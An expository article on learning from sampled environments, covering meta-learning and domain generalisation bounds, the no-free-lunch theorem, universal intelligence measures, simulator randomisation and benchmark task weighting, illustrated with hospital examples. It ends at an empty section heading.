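# Learning from sampled environments without specifying their distribution

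## What it means to learn from a sample of environments

Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the data a system meets in use come from the same source as its training data. In learning from sampled environments, a system instead trains in several settings, each with its own statistics, and then has to work in a new one. These settings are called *environments*. An environment might be a hospital with its own patients and machines, a kitchen with its own layout, or a level of a video game. Researchers usually assume that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from some probability distribution over environments, but they don't assume that anyone can write that distribution down. Two fields build on this idea: *meta-learning*, where the learner gets some data from the new environment before it is evaluated there, and *domain generalisation*, where it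 gets none.

For example, a company might train a diagnostic tool on patient records from ten hospitals and then sell it to an eleventh. Hospitals differ enough for this to be a problem. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models that predict deaths in intensive care, using data from two hospitals. The best models had an AUROC just under 90 when trained and tested at the same hospital. (AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so coin-flipping gets 50.) Models trained at one of the hospitals and tested at the other lost 6.45 to 11.5 points.

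### Learning in one hospital

The patients of a single hospital follow some distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is a patient's record and y is 1 if the patient has a given disease and 0 if not. A hypothesis h is a rule that turns a record into a guess at y. Its error, err(h, P), is the probability that the guess is wrong for a random patient of this hospital. The learner doesn't have access to P. It has m patients with known diagnoses, and it looks for a rule that makes few mistakes on them.

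The rules the learner may choose from form its *hypothesis class*. One small class contains, for each value of c, the rule "flag the patient if this blood marker exceeds c". The class is part of the learner's *bias*, which here means whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses before it sees any data. More patients won't help if the class contains no good rule, but a class that is too rich will contain rules that fit the m training patients by accident and fail on the next one.

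The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures this richness. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the threshold rules it is 1: moving c can flag or clear any single patient, but with two patients no threshold flags the one with the lower marker and clears the one with the higher. Rules that draw a straight line through a plot of two markers have VC dimension 3. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gives the standard guarantee for a class of VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m patients, every rule in the class satisfies

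err(h, P) ≤ (error of h on the training patients) + √[(32/m) · (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))].

For the straight-line rules and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.93 with 1,000 patients, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.11 with 100,000. Bounds like this are pessimistic because they hold for every P. They are attractive for the same reason, since they require only a sample from the patient population, not a description of it. But the guarantee covers only new patients from the same P, and the eleventh hospital has a different P.

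### Two levels of sampling

Baxter's proposal was to repeat the trick one level up. Let Q be a distribution over environments, so that a single draw from Q is a whole hospital, with its own P. The training data then arise in two steps:

1. Draw n environments P₁, …, Pₙ independently from Q.
2. From each Pᵢ, draw m examples independently.

The result is a table with n rows, one per hospital, and m patients in each row. (Equal rows only make the analysis easier; real hospitals differ in size.)

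Besides the patient records, the learner has information about which records come from the same hospital. It does not need the hospital's name or any other details about it, as *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper uses road signs to show how this grouping helps. In a set of images from Florida, latitude and longitude may predict the type of sign very well, because signs rarely move and the camera passes each junction many times. Those coordinates are useless for predicting signs in Wyoming. A learner with separate datasets for several states can check whether a feature that predicts sign type in one dataset also does so in the others. The diagnostic tool could check a ward code or scanner model number in the same way across hospitals.

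The learner isn't given a formula for Q, a list of the hospitals that Q might produce, or a measure of how similar two hospitals are. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses medical imaging as an example, where Q is a distribution over candidate hospitals, and its analysis never uses an explicit expression for Q. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) likewise puts no conditions on how environments relate, but it does assume that the hypothesis class contains at least one rule with tolerable error (say, below 0.3) in every environment. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since a learner can learn nothing from ten hospitals about an eleventh where every symptom means the opposite.

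The simplest way to use the table is to ignore its rows. *Pooled training* combines all the patients and picks the rule with the lowest average error across them. Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses it as the baseline for every more sophisticated method. If one hospital supplies 9,000 records and another 1,000, pooled training gives the larger one nine times the weight, which may or may not suit the eleventh hospital.

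### What happens at the eleventh hospital

Several research fields start from this same table and differ only in what they test the learner on. In *multi-task learning*, the learner uses similarities among the ten hospitals to do better at each one, and it is tested on new patients from those ten rather than on an eleventh hospital. Baxter set this case aside as ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis class, because he was interested in a stream of tasks that the learner hadn't yet seen.

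In domain generalisation, the company ships one fixed predictor, which the eleventh hospital uses unchanged. In meta-learning, the eleventh hospital first supplies some *adaptation data*, perhaps fifty patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the tool adjusts to them. The learner therefore carries over a bias from the ten hospitals, not a finished predictor. For Baxter, the bias is a hypothesis class, chosen from a family of classes so that it contains a good rule for most hospitals. Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, describe it more generally as a shared parameter, for instance the starting point of a neural network's training. A "meta-learner" computes this parameter from the n datasets, and a "base learner" combines it with the new environment's data to produce a predictor. Training often imitates this process. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain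 Generalization through Meta-Learning*, explain that each training task's data is split into a support set, from which the model adapts, and a query set, on which it is scored.

Hospitals can use a predictor as it is or adapt it to their own patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* concerns a model that three Dutch hospitals use to decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Further training on local patients can improve such a model's predictions, but it takes time and money. A small hospital may also have too few patients to train on, so a predictor that works without adaptation may be its only option.

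The border between the fields is less clear than the definitions suggest, because adaptation data may be unlabelled. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use *domain adaptation* for learners that have unlabelled data from the test environment during training, and "domain generalisation" for learners that have no test data at all. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, use the latter name for a method that does use unlabelled test data. They apply it to classifying blood cells by type, where each patient is an environment and each cell an example. The predictor uses the distribution of all of a new patient's unlabelled cells, which are adaptation data under the definitions above, to classify each cell.

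### Two goals

Suppose the tool is a fixed rule h. Its error at the next hospital is random because the hospital is random. There are two common ways to turn this error into a goal.

The *average goal* is a low expected error over a random environment, that is, a low value of E[err(h, P)] with P drawn from Q. For a meta-learner the error after adaptation takes the place of err(h, P). (Baxter's version idealises this step: he scores a hypothesis class by the error of the best rule it contains for each environment, averaged over Q.)

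The *most-environments goal* fixes a threshold τ and asks for error above τ in only a small fraction γ of environments. Dwork and colleagues write it as

Pr[err(h, P) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − γ, with P drawn from Q.

They also give an example in which two rules have the same average error but succeed in different shares of hospitals. One rule is perfect in three quarters of hospitals and wrong about every patient in the rest, while the other has an error of 0.25 everywhere. Both average 0.25, but with an error threshold of 0.3, the first fails in a quarter of hospitals and the second succeeds in all of them. A health ministry that counts misdiagnoses across the country might be indifferent between the two rules, but a hospital about to buy one shouldn't be, because the first could be wrong about all of its patients.

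A low average error limits the fraction of bad environments because, by Markov's inequality, the fraction with error of at least τ is at most the average error divided by τ. If τ is 0.3, an average error of 0.03 means that at most 10% of hospitals have error that high, but an average of 0.25 allows up to 83%. So meeting the average goal ensures that few environments are bad only when the average error is very small compared with τ.

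To find a rule that works in most environments, Eastwood and colleagues fix the share of environments, α, and look for the rule with the lowest error level that holds in at least that share. This level is the median error across environments when α = 0.5, and the worst-case error when α = 1, ignoring environments that have probability zero under Q. Because the learner has data from only finitely many environments, no guarantee can cover *every* conceivable environment without limits on how environments may differ.

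The average goal reduces easily to ordinary learning. Garg and colleagues observe that the expected error in a random environment is the error on a random example from a random environment. If we take the first patient from each of the n hospitals, these n patients are independent draws from the mixture of all hospitals, so the usual guarantees apply to them directly. But ten hospitals with 10,000 records each then yield a training set of ten patients. Garg and colleagues reasonably find this unsatisfying, and much of the theory tries to make better use of the other 99,990 records. Still, the argument shows that collecting more records from the same hospitals is no substitute for sampling more hospitals.

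### Whose "environment"?

Terminology in this area is inconsistent, and the word "environment" is especially confusing. Baxter uses it for the whole distribution over tasks, or strictly, for the pair made up of Q and the set of all possible tasks. Later researchers in meta-learning theory, including Chen and colleagues, do the same. In domain generalisation, an environment is usually a single setting, such as one hospital. "A new environment" can therefore mean either a new hospital or a new distribution over hospitals. From here on, "environment" always means one setting, and Q is the *distribution over environments*.

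| Source | One setting | Where settings come from |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter | task, P | environment, with distribution Q |
| Chen and colleagues | task, μ | environment, τ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | task, P | distribution μ over tasks |
| Garg and colleagues | domain or zone, z | meta-distribution |
| Eastwood and colleagues | domain or environment, e | meta-distribution, Q |
| Dwork and colleagues | domain, D | meta-distribution, P |

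Notation varies between papers, as terminology does. Chen and colleagues use μ for a single task, while Blanchard and colleagues use it for the distribution over tasks. Eastwood and colleagues write m for the number of environments and n for the number of examples in each, while Baxter does the reverse.

### What independence asks for

"Independent draws from a common distribution" involves two assumptions. First, given Q, knowing which hospitals have been sampled so far must not change the probabilities for the next one. Second, every hospital, including the eleventh, must come from the same Q. The first assumption is doubtful if one hospital chain contributes six of the ten datasets, all from the same records software. A training set of university hospitals followed by a sale to a rural clinic violates the second, and the guarantees no longer hold.

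Some experiments deliberately choose their environments instead of drawing them at random. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) used intensive-care data from 206 American hospitals ("cluster" is the statisticians' word for an environment). It ranked the hospitals by how far their average length of stay, on a logarithmic scale, was from the overall mean. The 20 hospitals furthest from the mean became the test set, and the next 10 became the training set. This makes sense as a stress test, but the resulting error does not estimate the error at a randomly drawn hospital.

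One reason to believe in a common Q comes from a weaker condition, *exchangeability*. *Do Finetti* (2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling its order leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and all later draws come from that urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The order of the colours carries no information, but the draws are dependent. The first ball is red with probability 0.5, and if it is red, the second is red with probability 0.82, because the first is evidence about which urn was selected. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) uses a similar pair of urns and attributes the dependence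 to the hidden parameter, which here is the choice of urn.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. It behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and every term were then drawn independently from it. Later mathematicians extended the result well beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Predictive PAC learnability* (2010) states that, in general, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is such a mixture. So if the terms are hospitals, the sequence is endless, and the order carries no information, then the hospitals are independent draws from some unknown distribution Q. Aldous (2009) writes in *More uses of exchangeability* that assuming exchangeable data is logically equivalent to assuming independent draws from an unknown distribution and placing a prior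 on that distribution.

The sequence must be infinite because a finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent draws from a single distribution. For example, one urban and one rural hospital in random order form an exchangeable pair, but the second is always of the other type, which no such mixture can guarantee. For ten hospitals drawn from several thousand, the discrepancy is small, because drawing without replacement from a long list is nearly the same as drawing with replacement.

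A bigger difficulty is that exchangeability is a judgement about the world, and it has to cover the eleventh hospital as well as the first ten. If the company knows beforehand that its next customer will be poorer or more remote than the others, or will come ten years after them, the order does carry information and the argument fails. If the judgement is sound, the theorem shows that Q exists, but not what shape it has. Aldous notes that the observed frequencies in an exchangeable sequence converge to the underlying distribution as the sequence grows. The company could therefore eventually learn Q from an unlimited number of fully observed hospitals, but it has only ten and observes each one only through its patients.

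## Why the distribution of real-world environments is hard to write down

If the company in the hospital example could write down Q, it could generate as many artificial hospitals as it liked and train on those, and it wouldn't need records from ten real ones. Researchers have tried to specify distributions over environments by treating all possibilities as equally likely, by favouring simple environments, by varying the settings of a simulator, and by listing real tasks and weighting them. In each case, researchers have to make a choice that the evidence doesn't settle, and the results can depend heavily on that choice.

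### Treating all possibilities as equally likely

Under a uniform distribution over environments, which looks like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about them, no learner beats any other on inputs it hasn't seen. David Wolpert published this result, known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in the 1990s.

Suppose a hospital records only whether each patient's main complaint is a cough, a rash or a fever, and that this complaint fully determines whether the patient has the disease (1) or not (0). The hospital then follows one of eight possible rules, or *target functions*. A learner sees the labels of patients with coughs and patients with rashes, and has to guess the label for fever. One learner, the copier, gives fever the same label as cough, while another, the contrarian, gives it the opposite label.

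| Cough (seen) | Rash (seen) | Fever (unseen) | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |

If all eight target functions are equally likely, every learner, including these two, has an expected error of 1/2 on fever. Whatever labels cough and rash have, exactly two target functions fit them, and those two disagree about fever, so any guess is right under only one of them.

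The argument also holds in larger cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with eight possible inputs, six of which have been seen. The two unseen inputs can be labelled in four ways. Every learner gets both labels right under one of these labellings, one label right under two, and neither right under the fourth. The general theorem also covers noisy labels. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this reading, cross-validation (choosing the rule that does best on data set aside for checking) has no more justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the rule that does worst.

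This is consistent with the VC guarantee from the previous section. When labels are random, no rule in a modest hypothesis class fits a large training set much better than random guessing, so the guarantee only gives an error bound of about 1/2.

Critics object that the uniform distribution isn't neutral, because under it the labels of seen inputs carry no information about the labels of unseen ones, so anyone who adopts it has already assumed that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that his critics have no better reason to adopt another weighting, since among all possible weightings as many favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse. But that count treats all weightings as equally likely, which is the same uniform assumption applied to the weightings themselves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has the burden of justifying a uniform distribution, which seems right.

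A weaker result holds without any distribution over target functions. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, learners see at most half of the possible inputs, and each has an expected error of at least 1/4 in some situation where another learner makes no errors. So a learner needs a bias that suits the environments it will meet. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the real distribution of target functions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points to non-uniform distributions under which every algorithm still has the same expected loss, so ruling out a uniform distribution isn't enough to favour one algorithm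 over another.

### Giving simple environments more weight

A uniform distribution over infinitely many possible environments is impossible, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter (2007) ran into this problem in *Universal Intelligence* when they tried to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They solved it by weighting each environment by its simplicity.

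In their set-up, an agent π and an environment μ take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which by assumption never exceeds 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer program can describe. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

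Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using the razor is part of being intelligent.

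Suppose each environment is weighted by 2 to the power of minus the length, in bits, of its shortest description. A hospital that takes a million bits to describe then has a weight of 2 to the power of minus a million, and the score depends almost entirely on tiny artificial worlds. This matters less for a learner that uses the weights only as a starting point, because its observations will soon rule out the tiny worlds. But the relative weights of the hospitals that remain possible still depend on the length of their descriptions, and there's no obvious reason why hospitals with short descriptions should be more common.

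Another difficulty is that nobody can compute K. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what all the shorter programs eventually produce, and no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. For practical tests, they suggest measures of complexity that count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes them computable. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to turn the definition into something one can estimate, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

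A computable substitute would still leave open which computer runs the programs. This *reference machine* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, whatever the environment. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But weights depend exponentially on K, so a 20-bit change can alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

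The choice of machine does limited harm in pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor with such a prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and that changing the machine raises the limit only by a constant. They then show that no similar guarantee holds for agents that act. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a weighting of this kind.

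Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. They take any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a prior that makes the agent, say, 99% confident that it is in this environment. The prior still counts as universal because every other environment keeps some positive weight. The agent never deviates as long as it expects the policy to earn more than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also never finds out that it is wrong, because the punishing environment and the normal ones look identical to an agent that obeys. In a game that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, such an agent could go on getting only a third of them right, fewer than by tossing a coin.

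The same trick undermines the intelligence score. Depending on the reference machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

One defence is to require a simple, natural machine. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected a switch between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but one would still have to choose the standard. This requirement may also exclude few machines. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, running the standard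 machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes just 7 extra bits in the 0.01 example. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction grows with the complexity of the policy, which is low for a policy as simple as "do nothing".

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best available in every environment in the class, whatever the reference machine. For the same purpose, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But a hospital could hardly accept an agent that, like BayesExp, has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Nor could it accept the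 performance standard, which compares the agent only with the best available from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap can meet it.

Occam's razor is also disputed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that a classifier based on complexity does well on all sufficiently simple problems if its training data are broad enough. That is an advantage over the uniform distribution, but the proof can't show that hospitals or kitchens present simple problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter respond to the no-free-lunch theorem by correctly pointing out that their distribution isn't uniform, but this doesn't show that it is the right one.

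### Randomising a simulator

Engineers usually care about a much narrower range of environments, and they can often simulate them. In *domain randomisation*, which Tobin and colleagues described in 2017, a robot's controller trains in many randomly altered versions of a simulator and then runs on the real robot without further training. A kitchen simulator might draw the floor's friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0 and a pan's weight between 0.5 and 3 kilograms. This distribution is explicit, and anyone with the program can sample from it. But the designer has decided which settings vary and how far, so if the simulator has no setting for spilt oil, kitchens with oil on the floor have probability zero.

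Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the designer's ranges matter when an agent can adapt. They used MAML, a meta-learning algorithm that looks for starting parameters from which an agent can learn a new environment in a few training steps. In their simplest task, a point has to move from the centre of a plane to a goal, and the goal's position differs between environments. They kept the settings of the original MAML experiments and changed only the square from which they drew the training goals. After training, they tested the agent on a grid of goals from −2 to 2 in both directions, with one adaptation step for each goal.

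| Range of each goal coordinate in training | Training runs that converged, out of five |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (the standard range) | 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 |

Four of the five runs with the widest training range failed, even though that range includes every test goal. According to Mehta and colleagues, an agent trained on too wide a distribution generally can't specialise to a particular environment even with more adaptation steps, while one trained on too narrow a distribution adapts badly to environments even slightly outside it.

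With only five runs per range, the difference between five successes and three could easily be luck, though the difference between five and one is harder to dismiss. The training settings also came from experiments with the standard range, and others might have suited the wide ranges better. Mehta and colleagues evaluated the agent at the end of training. Earlier work had reported the best version from any point in training, which hides this kind of instability.

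Results on harder tasks were mixed. When a simulated ant had to walk to a goal, the choice of training range made little difference, possibly because the reward had extra components that steadied training. When the ant had to run at a given speed, the range mattered a lot. Results were inconsistent for a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction. At a heading of 30 degrees, agents trained on headings from 0 to 180 degrees scored 221 ± 92, while those trained on the full circle scored 65 ± 5. Training on 180 to 360 degrees and testing at 330 mirrors the half-circle case and should give roughly the same score, but it gave 81 ± 22. Much of the apparent effect of the range in this task may therefore be noise.

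Mehta and colleagues also tried to automate part of the designer's choice. Their algorithm, Meta-ADR, concentrates training on environments where the agent behaves recognisably differently before and after adaptation, rather than drawing them uniformly. This made training more stable on the point task but barely improved performance for the running ant. Meta-ADR also picks environments only from within the designer's ranges, so it can't correct a bad choice of parameters or limits.

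### Listing real tasks and weighting them

The remaining approach is to list the real-world situations in which a system might work and weight them by importance, instead of starting from a formula or a simulator. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) does this for office work. It is an OpenAI benchmark on which experts compare documents, spreadsheets and other work from AI models with that of human professionals. If each task counts as an environment, the benchmark is a small weighted sample of the environments that an AI office worker would meet.

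Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2024. From each sector they chose up to five occupations with the largest total wages, considering only occupations whose work was mostly digital. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classify each occupation's tasks as digital or not, using the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with each task weighted by the average of its O*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals in those occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

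The procedure is unusually explicit, so its choices are easy to see. The wages come from government statistics and the ratings from O*NET surveys, but the researchers set the 5% and 60% thresholds, and a language model classified work as digital or non-digital. Total wages affect only which occupations are included. Each occupation then contributes five tasks to the public set, however many people work in it. In the 2025 results, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Success rates varied widely between occupations, so weighting them by wages or employment could have produced a different figure from the same comparisons.

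GDPval omits a lot of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues list many of the omissions. It has no manual work, and no tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. The public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET's classification, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks the researchers counted. The instructions also supply the full context, which workers often have to find out for themselves. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A list based on wages also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative.

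Adding tasks fills some of these gaps but does not determine the weights. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations missing from GDPval, and states that the set is not a GDP-weighted sample. When nobody chooses the weights deliberately, they depend on what researchers find convenient to test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks concentrated on programming, while most employment and economic value lay elsewhere. In response, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) asks only that a benchmark state which work it represents and which part of that work its score evaluates.

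### Unknown or ill-defined

A distribution may be hard to write down because nobody knows it, or because the words used to describe it fit more than one distribution. More samples help in the first case, but they can't determine what the words mean.

Suppose a regulator keeps a list of licensed hospitals, and the company chooses both its training hospitals and its next customer by lottery from that list. Q then exists because the lottery defines it. Nobody can describe in advance what a randomly chosen hospital will be like, but every draw provides evidence. Theories of learning from sampled environments assume this situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a distinction from Giraud-Carrier and Provost between two assumptions. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the process that presents us with learning problems doesn't make them all equally likely. The strong assumption is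 that we also know its distribution, at least to a useful approximation. A meta-learner doesn't need the strong assumption because it estimates a suitable prior from earlier tasks.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that a distribution over all possible learning situations is meaningful. Someone has to justify its probabilities if they are degrees of belief, or explain what process in the universe generates learning situations at random if they are physical chances. The lottery avoids the problem because it is such a process. A company without a lottery can instead use de Finetti's theorem if it considers the order of its hospitals irrelevant. Both approaches require someone to decide which environments may be drawn, and in practice often no one has made that decision.

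One difficulty is that the unit may be undecided. An environment could be a hospital, a ward, or a ward during a particular month. Suppose one hospital has a single ward and another has nine, and a diagnostic rule has an error of 0.4 in the small hospital and 0.1 in every ward of the large one. Its average error is 0.25 over hospitals but 0.13 over wards. With an error threshold of 0.3, the rule fails in half of the hospitals but only a tenth of the wards. Both ways of counting are correct, and no amount of patient data will show which one to use. Office work has the same problem. O*NET divides it into 41 general activities, while *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* groups O*NET's task descriptions into 18, so giving every activity equal weight would produce a different mix of tasks from each list.

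The world also changes, so "the distribution of hospitals" refers to something different in 2019 than it does after a pandemic, a new records system or a round of closures. Adding a date makes the phrase precise again, but the company cares about the years when customers will use its tool, and it can't sample from those yet.

The hardest case is a learner that changes its own environments. Suppose the diagnostic tool flags patients who are likely to develop an infection, and doctors treat them early. Fewer of those patients become infected, so the tool changes the relationship between records and outcomes. The expected error under Q is no longer a fixed target, because Q depends on which rule the hospitals use. Legg and Hutter's definition handles part of this, because their environments respond to the agent's actions. Each environment would describe what happens at a hospital under every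 possible pattern of flags. That doesn't help when the tool affects which environments exist, for example if small clinics close because larger hospitals with the tool take their patients. GDPval's list could shift in the same way, since it depends on what American employers paid for digital work in 2024. If AI systems take over much of that work, both the wages and the tasks will change.

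## How many environments it takes when the learner can adapt

Suppose the regulator's lottery from the previous section exists, so the company can draw as many hospitals from Q as it can afford. It then has to decide how many hospitals to pay for and how many patients to record in each. The answer depends on whether the tool can adapt to the next hospital, as it does in meta-learning. (A company that ships one fixed rule faces a different calculation, which Dwork and colleagues worked out and which the next section explains.)

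### Picking a class from a family

In Baxter's model, the learner chooses a hypothesis class from a family of classes. Suppose every hospital measures the same 100 blood markers, and one marker reveals the disease. Hospitals calibrate their machines differently, so the right cut-off varies. The threshold rules for each marker form a class, and the 100 classes form the family.

For each of the 100 markers, the learner finds the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes in each training hospital, then averages the resulting error rates over the n hospitals. It keeps the marker with the lowest average. At the eleventh hospital it only has to find a cut-off for that marker.

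The training average is too optimistic, because the learner chose each cut-off to suit the same patients on whom it counted the mistakes. The training hospitals may also be unrepresentative. Baxter's main theorem states how much data makes both problems small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every class in the family (the error of its best rule in each environment, averaged over Q) is then at most ε above its training average. For a family of N classes, it is enough to have

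n ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8N/δ)

environments, provided that each also supplies enough examples, which means at least 64/ε².

With 100 markers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 248,000 hospitals with at least 6,400 patients each. These numbers are impractically large because the bound has to hold for every Q and its constants are loose. The number of hospitals grows slowly with N, rising by less than half when the number of markers goes from 100 to 10,000. For infinite families, Baxter replaces N with a *covering number*, which is the number of classes needed for every class in the family to be close to at least one of them.

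The benefit comes at the new hospital, where the number of patients the learner needs depends on the richness of the one class it has chosen. A learner that skipped the first stage would have no basis for choosing a marker, so it would have to search the whole family using only the new hospital's patients.

Someone still has to choose the family, and Baxter calls this choice the learner's *hyper-bias*. If none of the 100 markers is related to the disease, adding hospitals will not help. If the family contains only the class of all possible rules, the learner gains nothing because it has no other class to choose. Baxter argues that choosing a family is often much easier than choosing a class, because a person can say "some set of features works for all these problems" without knowing which features they are.

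### Learning shared features

His main application builds on that idea. Every hospital uses the same neural network to turn each patient's record into k numbers, called features. Each hospital has its own final layer, which combines the features into a diagnosis using k + 1 weights. Choosing a class now means choosing the W weights of the shared network.

Baxter proves that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, O(b) environments are enough, with O(a + b/n) examples from each, where n is the number of environments. The quantity a is the number of examples that one environment would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b measures the complexity of the set of possible features. For the network, a is k + 1, the number of output weights, and b is W, the number of feature weights.

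The table shows the shape of the second expression for a = 10 and b = 10,000. These values are invented, and the O-notation leaves out constants, so the entries aren't reliable estimates of the number of patients.

| Environments, n | Examples in each, a + b/n | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

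A single hospital has to supply all the examples needed to learn the features. With more hospitals, each supplies a share of those examples, plus the fixed number needed to fit its own final layer. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) describes Baxter's bound in the same way, as spreading the examples needed to learn the representation over the tasks. How much this reduces the number each hospital needs depends on the relative sizes of a and b. If there are no shared weights to learn, b is zero and adding hospitals doesn't reduce that number.

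The upper rows of the table concern only accuracy on new patients from the *training* hospitals. The guarantee for a new hospital also requires n to be of order b, and only the last row comes near that. A network with a million feature weights would need on the order of a million environments.

These numbers are sufficient, but learners can do well with far fewer. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett treated each Japanese character as an environment, with the task of telling it from all the others. They trained a metric, a measure of how different two images are, on 400 characters, then kept it fixed while learning 2,600 characters not used in training. The theory behind this metric assumes that environments share a distribution of inputs and differ only in how they label them. That is reasonable for characters from one script, but hospitals also differ in their patients.

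### Learning a prior

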